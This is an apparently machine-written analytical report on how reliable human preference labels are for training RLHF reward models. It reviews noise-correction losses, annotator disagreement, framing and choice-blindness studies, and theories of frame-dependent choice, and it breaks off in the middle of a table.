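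Error estimates of 10% and 39% for the same labels can't both describe how often annotators hit the wrong button. Counting errors requires a view of what the right labels would have been, which the recorded labels don't show. If 64% of labels for a pair favour A, the true reward gap may be 1 with a fifth of the labels flipped, or 0.57 with none flipped.

A designer can estimate the error rate e from pairs where one reply is plainly better, such as a correct answer against gibberish. Nearly every label favouring the gibberish must be a slip, so the share of such labels is roughly e. Applying that estimate to harder pairs assumes that people slip equally often on both.

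### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop that assumption. They estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the lengths of the replies, how predictable the language model finds their text, and the scores it currently gives them. Their loss then fits the recorded choices directly:

loss = −log[e + (1 − 2e)σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)],

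with e now specific to the pair. The average of this loss differs from the clean loss, which is why Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call losses of this form biased. But Xu and colleagues prove that its minimum is in the same place if the flip rates are right.

The two corrections respond very differently to a label that contradicts the model's scores. Suppose the model scores A five points above B, and a label for B arrives. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score gap has size 0.99. With e at 0.2, the unbiased correction raises this to 1.33, while Xu and colleagues' loss lowers it to 0.02, in effect treating the label as a mistake. If the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds one half, their method trains the model towards the reply the annotator rejected.

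This makes the estimates of e crucial, but the theory behind them is somewhat circular. The method learns the right preferences if its flip rates are accurate, and the proof that it learns accurate flip rates assumes that it already has the right preferences. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so Xu and colleagues fit the flip rates early in training. When they skipped this step in a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 97–99% to 77–85%.

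In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated judgements. With 40% of labels flipped, their method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO. However, the simulation flipped every pair whose simulated flip probability exceeded 0.8, so the errors followed a rule based on features of the text. A method that finds the rule can reverse the flips, which would explain why theirs did no worse with 40% flipped than with 20%. With no added flips, their method was about five percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO, but its responses beat the starting model's no more often (66.9% of the time, against 67.0% for ordinary DPO).

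The flip rate in these models also stays the same if the two replies swap places, so it can represent annotators who make more mistakes on long replies, but not annotators who favour the longer reply. Methods built for undirected errors can do worse than no correction when the errors are directed. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), researchers selectively flipped labels so that shorter replies appeared better. Once they had flipped 20% or more, Dr.DPO, which models noise explicitly, did worse than ordinary DPO.

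### Disagreement that is not error

All of these corrections assume that a label which goes against the pattern is probably a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

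Three of the researchers then coded 50 such disagreements from each dataset by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most common was verbosity, which they identified in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the replies are 356 and 53 words long. Other disagreements came from formatting, taste in creative writing, whether to refuse a request, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as these influenced over 75% of disagreements. Mistakes in the replies, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample.

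These shares are rough estimates because the samples were small and the coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The coders also inferred the causes from the replies instead of asking the annotators, so a disagreement they attributed to a difference in length could still have come from an annotator hitting the wrong button. Even so, most of these disagreements would be hard to explain as slips.

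If the minority's choices aren't slips, correcting for them makes the scores worse. Suppose a designer wrongly assumes a flip rate of 20% for the 73 annotators who want warmth and the 27 who want bluntness. Solving the flip formula for p gives (0.73 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 88%. The correction doubles the score gap from one point to two and discounts more than half of the minority, though no annotator made a mistake. At an assumed rate of 27%, the estimated minority falls to zero and the gap becomes infinite.

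Even if the labels are left uncorrected, a reward model's scores may not reflect disagreement among annotators. In principle, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every annotator's label should score two replies similarly when annotators are divided between them. But in Zhang and colleagues' models, the score gaps for divided pairs were similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed, and using small gaps to identify divided pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. In the same study, reward models that predict a spread of scores for each reply identified divided pairs somewhat better than chance, and the best of them predicted which reply people chose as accurately as the standard models did.

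A spread of scores shows that annotators differed, but not whether each would give the same answer again, because the datasets contain only one judgement per annotator for each pair. An annotator who favoured the 53-word answer about necklaces may always like brevity, or she may have liked it only on that occasion, given how the question and the screen presented it.

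## Evidence that annotators' answers change with wording, display and occasion

Psychologists and political scientists documented that people's answers can be unstable decades before anyone trained a reward model. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. In this version, 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first.

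Psychologists call this a framing effect. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), people tend to choose the certain option when the wording presents gains, and take more risks when it presents losses. Each student read only one version, so the experiment doesn't show any individual changing her choice. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version.

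Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) kept the options the same and changed the kind of answer they asked for. They used pairs of gambles with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose to play the safer gamble but demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. Of 173 people in the first experiment, 127 (73%) did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble.

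Such preference reversals are hard to explain if people look up a ranking in their heads. Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient. Asking for a price draws attention to the $16, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning.

Some people may have nothing to construct a preference from. Philip Converse (1964) studied Americans' answers to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 would have done so by chance. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers matched about as poorly after two years as after four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the match would have worsened with time. Converse concluded that some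 respondents had firm views and the rest were in effect answering at random. An answer from someone who has no view is called a non-attitude. If everyone either has a fixed view or answers at random, agreement of 13 in 20 implies that only 30% have a fixed view.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the data behind RLHF contain both non-attitudes and constructed preferences. They sort annotators' answers into four types:

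- A non-attitude carries no information about what the annotator values, so designers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference carries some information, but it depends on which considerations the annotator had in mind. Designers should interpret it cautiously and ask better questions.
- A measurement artifact comes from confusion about the task or careless reading. Designers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
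- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and is suitable for training.

Repeating questions can help to separate these, but it can't detect when annotators understand the question differently. If one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both may answer consistently while disagreeing about what the word means.

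In most RLHF datasets, no one rates the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's scores on similar prompts in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries score chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find the similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within an annotator's scores.

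| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share of all pairs | Median annotator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why the two PRISM percentages are so far apart. The median of 56.4% probably comes from a larger pool, though a few very consistent people could instead have supplied most of the 683 pairs. In a robustness check in the paper's appendix, the same similarity threshold gives 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The average difference reported for PRISM, 23.7 points, probably comes from this larger pool too. The 136 inconsistent pairs among the 683 would have to differ by roughly 60 points or more to produce that average, and the exact repeats among those 136 differ by only 35.

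If so, the 56.4% is weak evidence of inconsistency. PRISM participants score several models' replies to the same message, and the researchers matched pairs by prompt. Someone who scores a good reply 80 and a poor reply to the same prompt 40 would count as inconsistent. The smaller set has the same problem, because 135 of its 136 inconsistent pairs have identical prompts but only 65 have identical replies.

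The threshold can also miss unreliable annotators. Someone who scores everything near 100 will never produce a 15-point difference, so she counts as consistent even if she reads nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues tried scaling the threshold to how much each annotator's scores usually differ. In the larger PRISM pool, the inconsistent share was 46% with a threshold of one standard deviation and 21% with two, so the measured rate depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

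### The same reply, scored twice

The best test in PRISM uses 44 cases in which the same annotator scored the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt on different occasions. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

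Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as measurement artifacts and one (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They classified the Kanye West answer as a constructed preference because an annotator could reasonably see it as balanced or as evasive. The artifacts included one annotator's scores of 47 and then 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message.

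We can't use these percentages to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for score differences of at least 15 points and don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar messages as non-attitudes, but none of those on subjective, value-laden or creative tasks. This is partly a result of their coding rule, which was to count a case as a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference.

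The "Hello" scores may also have differed because PRISM participants often score a reply alongside other models' replies. A plain greeting might seem poor next to a friendlier one and good next to a broken one. The scores would then still depend on the display, but the annotator would have had a reason for each.

### The same request, worded differently

PluriHarms compared annotators' scores for seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged three of the pairs equivalent in harm, and these gave 281 comparisons between two scores from the same annotator. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

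The results varied widely between pairs. For one pair of requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% of annotators gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, and one scored them 100 and 0. The average was 79.6 for the version about ignoring alarms and 64.7 for the version about suppressing automatic shutdown, so the wording seems to have moved people in a common direction. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app produced almost as many large differences (22.2%), but their averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences mostly cancelled out, as random noise would. In the third pair, about Goldman Sachs executives, the averages were identical and only 5% of the differences were large.

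This comparison has no baseline. If annotators had scored the identical reactor prompt twice, some of those scores would also have differed by more than 30 points, and only the excess over that number would be due to wording. A single researcher judged the paired prompts equivalent, and that judgement is debatable. The Goldman Sachs prompts are both harmless, but they are different questions (which degrees are common among senior executives, and where the chief executive studied). An annotator could also think that ignoring alarms to increase reactivity quickly is more dangerous than maximising power output, in which case a different score would be a response to content and not a mistake.

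According to the researchers, the other four pairs did differ in harm. In 7.9% of those comparisons, annotators scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, but concede that this annotator may have misunderstood the scale.

They also surveyed 15 people. The survey came closer to testing a frame in the strict sense, because one variation changed the question but not the reply. Some items asked participants how much they liked an answer, and others asked how much they preferred it. For two reworded pairs of harmful prompts, the average score changed by 17.7 points, a statistically significant shift for one pair. About 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed their scores by 15 points or more on equivalent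 content. These results are hard to reconcile, since the averages could hardly change so much if 13 of the 15 people changed their scores by less than 15 points. The researchers describe the survey as small and not a controlled behavioural experiment.

### From ratings to choices

An annotator's ratings can change without changing her choice. Suppose she gives the warm reply to the panicking presenter 87 and the blunt one 70, then a week later, in a harsher mood, gives them 54 and 37. She would choose the warm reply both times because both scores fell by 33 points. If the blunt reply had stayed at 70, she would have chosen it the second time.

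PRISM and PluriHarms ratings therefore can't show how often pairwise labels would change. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete replies can be a more direct task than answering the questions Converse studied, and that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) cites earlier research in which comparisons were more reliable than ratings and varied less between annotators. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers were inconsistent because choosing between two options and putting a number on each can favour different options, so stable ratings wouldn't guarantee that choices agree with them.

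### What happens when the inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out highly inconsistent PluriHarms annotators flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The filter uses a different measure from the 15-point threshold. The researchers grouped prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

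inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of prompts came at random from all her ratings.

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they would in a random selection. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the half with higher ratios. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

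The headline figures overstate the effect of filtering. The paper doesn't give the total number of prompts behind its 18.6%. Seventeen prompts would be 18.6% of about 91, while 17 and 11 together would be 18.6% of about 150, in which case removing the inconsistent half flipped about 11%. The 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, so dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by half that, or 6.6 points. The researchers also didn't compare their filter with keeping a random half of the annotators, which would probably flip some close prompts too.

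A more serious problem is that the variance within a theme comes from ratings of different prompts, which may deserve different ratings. Dividing by each annotator's own variance doesn't fix this, though it does keep someone who rates everything near 100 from automatically looking consistent. Suppose two annotators each rate five dangerous prompts from one theme and five harmless ones. The strict annotator gives every dangerous prompt 100 and every harmless one 0. The lenient annotator gives the dangerous prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, according to how dangerous they seem, and the harmless ones 0. The strict annotator's ratio is 0 and the lenient annotator's is about 0.7, so the lenient annotator looks much less consistent, even if she would give the same ratings again.

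Her average rating is also lower, at 30 compared with 50. The upper limit of the scale can therefore produce the reported correlation between strictness and consistency even if every annotator is reliable. The filter may have removed some careless annotators, but it may also have removed people who distinguish between degrees of harm. Whether a designer is entitled to drop either group is a separate question.

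### The replies to objections

Much of this inconsistency could be inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persists among annotators who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with wording and type of content. The persistence is some evidence against inattention. The variation is weaker evidence, because attention probably varies with content too. For example, few people read a greeting closely.

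Someone could also accept the results but argue that a richer statistical model can handle them, for example one with a separate error rate for each annotator or item. The researchers agree that such models are available, but object that a single noise distribution would treat answers that contain no information the same as answers that are informative as long as the framing stays fixed. They say designers should discard the first kind and may be able to use the second. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, which a standard noise model can't represent. This last claim is only as reliable as the inconsistency ratio it is based on.

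Averaging over a large dataset removes only errors that favour neither side. If developers say that errors average out and that RLHF works well enough, the strength of that defence depends on how many errors are systematic. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets or how much they affect finished models. They also leave open whether filtering on consistency would improve a reward model. They answer the complaint that testing costs too much by saying that even a small set of repeated items would help. Developers now rely more on checkable rewards and AI judges, but the researchers think human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

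PluriHarms found no easy way to predict which annotators will be inconsistent. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in the ratio, so a company couldn't solve the problem by recruiting different people.

### Do annotators remember what they chose?

Wu, who also ran the label-reversal experiments, tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choices. Wu recruited 50 paid participants through Prolific, an online research service. Each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and explained ten of their choices in writing. For four of those ten, the page showed the reply the participant had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. The page did not show the other reply or the letters A and B.

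Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant chose a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with the devil. Wu's page then showed the other reply as their choice. That reply wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness". In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

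Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences, but the swap came after the choice, so failing to notice it doesn't show that an annotator would choose differently if she saw the pair again. An annotator with a firm preference might miss the swap because she trusts the software and skims the next page, while one who chose at random might notice it because she has a good memory. The swap also doesn't resemble ordinary annotation, where the software records the click and nobody asks about it afterwards. Wu leaves the stability of preferences under repetition to future work.

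The explanations suggest that many people had reasons for their original choice. In 34.5% of swaps, the explanation matched the reply the person had chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. In 21%, it matched the reply on the screen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. People spotted the swap in the remaining 9%. Language models did most of this coding, with manual checks, so the exact shares are uncertain.

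The experiment is better evidence against relying on explanations to validate labels. About a fifth of the time, people gave reasons for preferring a reply they had rejected seconds or minutes earlier. When they missed a swap, their explanations had the same length and speed as those for real choices. A designer who asks annotators for reasons will therefore get some reasons that had nothing to do with the choice. Wu also cites studies in which swapping people's choices of faces or political positions changed their later choices. Those studies show that false feedback can shift a preference, but not that people had no preference before.

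### Evidence from pairwise labels

Few controlled experiments have tested how framing affects pairwise labels. To isolate the effect of a frame, researchers would need to show people the same two replies with differently worded instructions or a different layout, and repeat some pairs unchanged to see how often people change their answers anyway. Apart from interface experiments that deliberately steer annotators, recent work consists mostly of repeat tests, correlations in existing data and proposals for audits.

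Other differences between questions can be mistaken for a wording effect if a study doesn't control for them. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested people as well as models. The people always saw the gain wording in two early scenarios (an outbreak and a fund) and the loss wording in two later ones (a storm and a wildfire). The researchers acknowledge that the topic or position of the scenarios, as well as the wording, could explain differences between the answers.

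The most direct evidence on whether annotators repeat their choices comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people compared pairs of replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Consistency was low when they had first called a reply "slightly better", so the researchers used only the "much better" labels to test their models.

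If we ignore ties and assume that the two answers are independent, 68% agreement is what we would expect from people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time. That 80% could reflect either a score gap of about 1.4 points or people with firm preferences flipping their answers 20% of the time. With 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could easily lie between 57% and 77%, and the range is actually wider because only ten people took part.

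*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much greater stability. Annotators saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order of the replies reversed, and no rating on a five-point scale moved by more than one point. However, they rated how similar the replies were, which is probably easier than judging which is better. A one-point change can also matter a lot on a preference scale, because it can turn "slightly better" into "about the same" and so remove the preference label.

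**Order.** Position can strongly influence people's choices without their realising it. Wu recounts a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found no such effect in annotators' labels, with people preferring the second reply almost exactly 50% of the time. One AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the second reply more than 60% of the time.

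The human figure is reassuring only if the annotators saw the replies in the order the researchers analysed. If someone shuffled the pairs after labelling, the figure would be close to 50% even if the annotators had favoured one side. An even split could also occur if some annotators favoured the left and others the right.

**Opening text.** Researchers have proposed that the start of a reply disproportionately influences annotators, because they may form a view early or stop reading. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, lists this among the risks to its data, along with slow replies and votes by people who haven't read both answers. It cites earlier work on the influence of openings but doesn't measure any of these risks. *Tracing How Annotators Think* records the path readers take through a prompt and two replies. Such data could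 show whether annotators who read only the openings choose differently from those who finish.

**Length and formatting.** The measured evidence here is much larger. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from the same French website. In their main model, which used 127,092 of the votes, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds. For a reply with an initial 50% chance of winning, these increases correspond to chances of 52.6% and 53.9%.

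Zilinskas and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of length, bold text and lists, because longer replies tend to have more of both. It is also unclear from the votes whether bold text causes wins, since a model that formats its answers well may also write better ones. A causal estimate would require replies that differ in length or formatting but not in substance. Even then, an annotator may have good reasons to want more detail or less. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen replies were only about three words longer than the rejected ones on average.

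**Fatigue.** *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. On average they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row at the start, and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the sixth or seventh batch. The increase was clear for two of the three, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same batches. The annotators seem to have been paying less attention, although later batches might also have contained more similar texts in a row. In pairwise work, the equivalent would be repeatedly choosing the reply on the same side, which adds only random noise if the software randomises which side each reply appears on.

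**Annotators' state of mind.** Tiredness or distress might also change what annotators like, which shuffling would not fix. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under sustained strain may favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Some of the strain could come from prompts about self-harm or abuse, and some from moderation work that the same people do for the same contractor.

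If p₀ is the usual probability of choosing a reply, f the fraction of labels that people give under strain, and δ the change in probability that strain causes, then

overall probability = p₀ + fδ.

Suppose annotators are normally evenly split between the warm reply and the blunt one, but strained annotators choose the warm reply 65% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, the warm reply's overall share is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 53%. The reward model would learn to score the warm reply about 0.12 points higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove this gap.

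Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to measure. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1. Their labels then give about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The shift stays the same size, but the designer's estimate of it becomes much less precise.

All these values are hypothetical. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no measurements of how that strain affects pairwise choices. They propose an audit in which outsiders could check whether finished models become especially validating when users are distressed. But companies could also produce that pattern by deliberately training for warmth. A more direct test would check whether annotators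 increasingly favour validating replies as they see more distressing material, but this requires individual work histories that only the companies and their contractors hold.

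## What a frame-dependent choice says about preference

Suppose an annotator picks the warm reply to the panicking presenter under one layout and the blunt reply under another. A sceptic could argue that her labels record only choices:

1. A preference between two replies does not depend on how the screen displays them.
2. Annotators' choices between the replies do depend on the display.
3. So these choices do not express preferences between the replies.

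The first premise can mean that a preference for A over B is about the replies and not their display, which is true by definition. It can also mean that a person's preference stays the same when the display changes, which is a psychological claim. The argument depends on the psychological claim, but it is appealing mostly because the definition is true. The psychological claim is false if people construct preferences while answering. Similarly, a juror's belief in a defendant's guilt is about the defendant, but the order of the witnesses can still change it.

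A reversal alone does not establish the second premise, because the Bradley-Terry model allows some reversals even when nothing about the comparison changes. To show that display matters, researchers have to find that the probability of picking A differs between frames. Most of the evidence for such a difference comes from ratings, and little comes from pairwise labels.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. If an annotator has a fixed preference and picks A in one frame and B in another, one of her choices must go against it, but the other may still express it. Similarly, a thermometer that reads too high in the sun can still be accurate in the shade. To rule out both choices, the sceptic would have to add that a choice expresses a preference only if nothing else influenced it. By that standard, most purchases wouldn't express preferences either, since shops arrange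 their shelves to influence customers.

Group figures support the conclusion even less. Suppose 70% of annotators pick A in frame f and 40% pick A in frame g, and each annotator always answers the same way within a frame. Then between 10% and 70% of annotators pick the same reply in both frames, so the frame may have changed the choices of only 30%.

The argument does show that before interpreting a label as a preference, a designer needs to know something about the frame and how it affected the annotator.

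### Four readings of a reversal

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, write c(A, f) for the option a person picks from a set A in frame f. This report already uses A for the warm reply, so c({A, B}, f) = A means that the annotator picks the warm reply in frame f. Her choice reverses if c({A, B}, g) = B in another frame g. This reversal can be interpreted in at least four ways.

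The annotator may have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues represent her latent preference by a variable with one value for each reply and one for "none", and point out that a single answer can't show whether the value is "none". This reading is most plausible when she has no stake in the question and has to give an answer. Survey researchers have found that adding a "don't know" option changes the distribution of answers dramatically, which suggests that many people answer only because they have to. An annotator with no preference may still answer consistently. For example, she may always click on the left, and so choose the same reply each time until someone swaps their positions.

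An annotator whose choice depends on the frame may still have a preference that the frame distorted. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person with two rankings, one for how readily she notices each option and one for how much she likes it. She considers the first n options she notices and picks the one she likes best. When an annotator compares two replies, she picks whichever she notices first if n is 1. If n is 2, she considers both and picks the one she prefers, so a designer who knew n could recover her preference from that choice. The case for distortion is strongest when annotators themselves would disown the influence, for example if they learned they had picked a reply because it was on the left.

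The annotator may have constructed a weak preference. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. If the warm reply's kindness comes to mind three times in four, and its lack of urgency otherwise, the annotator will pick that reply 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that 75% can measure a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry model would convert it to a reward gap of 1.1 points. But the figure is a frequency over a particular set of contexts, and it could also result from no preference at all, or from sensitivity to wording and order that a reward model shouldn't learn.

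Or she may have a firm preference that depends on context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the example of two answers to "Why is the sky blue?", one suited to a scientific reader and one to a five-year-old. They borrow a distinction from Sen, who called a value judgement basic if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances and non-basic otherwise. They think many comparisons, perhaps most, require non-basic judgements but don't specify the circumstances. This could partly explain why annotators agree only about 65% of the time.

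To study such reversals, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate over 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers depends on the context. A small reward model picked the right answer 51.0% of the time without the context and 86.7% with it. This shows that context can determine which answer is better, but because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples to be clear, it doesn't show that context causes many of the reversals in real labels.

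On this last reading, what changed between the two choices was not really a frame, which Salant and Rubinstein define as information that affects choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A matchmaker who picks different men for different women is not showing a framing effect, because how good a match is depends on the woman as well as the man.

Researchers could in principle separate the four readings by repeating the question and then showing the annotator her conflicting answers:

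| Source of the reversal | Same frame again | When she sees both answers |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Matches only by chance or habit | Has no reason to keep either |
| Distorted preference | Usually gives the same answer | Keeps one and calls the other a mistake |
| Weak, constructed preference | Often reverses | May settle on either |
| Context-dependent preference | Gives the same answer if the context is the same | Keeps both and explains when each applies |

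The right-hand column is less reliable than it looks. In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, people often defended replies they had rejected, so an annotator might also defend an answer she gave by mistake.

### Trying the readings on three cases

Ghafouri and colleagues had only scores as evidence, and they describe their classifications as interpretations. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same behaviour. Three of their cases, all ratings of single items, show how far the same scores allow different interpretations.

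Ghafouri and colleagues reasonably guess that the annotator who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 had no preference. Distortion is a poor explanation because, whatever her true score was, at least two of the three scores must have missed it by 20 points or more, and nobody has suggested what could cause such large errors on such a simple item. If she had a weak preference, her average of 53 would be the best estimate, but its standard error is about 26 points, so it is almost useless to a designer.

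Context is a more serious alternative explanation, since the neighbouring replies may have differed each time. A researcher could check whether the greeting kept the same rank among those replies. If it did, pairwise labels would have looked perfectly consistent.

The rule behind this classification also produced some odd results. Ghafouri and colleagues classed seven of eight inconsistencies on factual prompts as non-attitudes. In one of these, an annotator scored an accurate explanation of the rules about burying a geocache at 89 once and 15 another time. People generally prefer accurate answers, so she may have been careless, or wrongly believed one of those times that the answer was false.

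**The celebrity role model.** The annotator scored the same neutral answer about Kanye West at 87 and 54. If she constructed her preference each time, her average of about 70 is a fair summary, and a rival answer that she always scored 70 would beat this one about half the time.

But the annotator may also have imagined a child asking for guidance on one occasion and an adult asking for an opinion on the other. In that case, each score is right for the user she imagined, and the average is wrong for both. To treat one score as distorted, a designer would have to decide whether the answer only seemed balanced or only seemed evasive, and the scores give no basis for deciding. The annotator may also not care how chatbots discuss celebrities. Both scores are above the midpoint, but someone scoring at random would produce that result a quarter of the time.

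The annotator who scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0 for harm very likely had a view on whether sabotaging a reactor is harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues again call her preference constructed, but treating it as weak would give an average score of 50, which implies moderate harm, a judgement she didn't make either time.

Distortion is the better explanation. The version she scored 0 was a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which she may have read as a question about efficiency. If so, the wording changed her belief about the request but not her values, much as Sam's mistake about the wasabi didn't reflect his tastes. She would presumably raise the lower score if someone explained the request to her. She might also think one request is more dangerous than the other, but that could hardly justify a difference of 100 points.

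### What remains when the frame is missing

Reward-modelling datasets rarely record the frame, and Salant and Rubinstein show how much information this can lose. An observer who can't see the frame can at best list the options that a person picks from a set in at least one frame. That list is {A, B} for an annotator who picks A under one layout and B under another, and also for an annotator who is indifferent between them.

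In one of their examples, a shopper multiplies the value of each product to her by the number of advertisements for it, and buys the product with the highest result. Enough advertising can make her buy any product, so the observer's list always contains everything on sale. She still has definite values, and someone who counted the advertisements could learn about them from her purchases.

The limited-attention model has a similar problem. Without knowing n, an observer can conclude that one reply ranks above another only if the annotator both notices it first and prefers it. Swapping the order in which she notices replies with the order in which she prefers them would give the same conclusion, so the observer can't tell which order is her preference.

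Other cases fit no single ranking. Suppose someone picks her favourite option when she is in a good mood and her least favourite when she is in a bad one. She never picks the middle one when offered all three, but she sometimes picks it from a pair. Salant and Rubinstein also warn that even when a ranking reproduces someone's choices, treating it as a measure of her well-being requires a further, strong assumption.

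### Ranking only what no frame reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious rule for conflicting choices. The analyst ranks x above y only if, in every frame the analyst admits, the person never picks y when x is available. They prove that, under weak assumptions, the resulting ranking has no loops. It also makes as many distinctions as any criterion can without overruling a choice.

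Suppose an annotator compares the warm reply (A), the blunt reply (B), the curt reply with a rehearsal plan (C), and some gibberish (D). She orders them A, C, B, D when asked which she likes more, and B, A, C, D when asked which she prefers.

| Pair | "Like more" | "Prefer" | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
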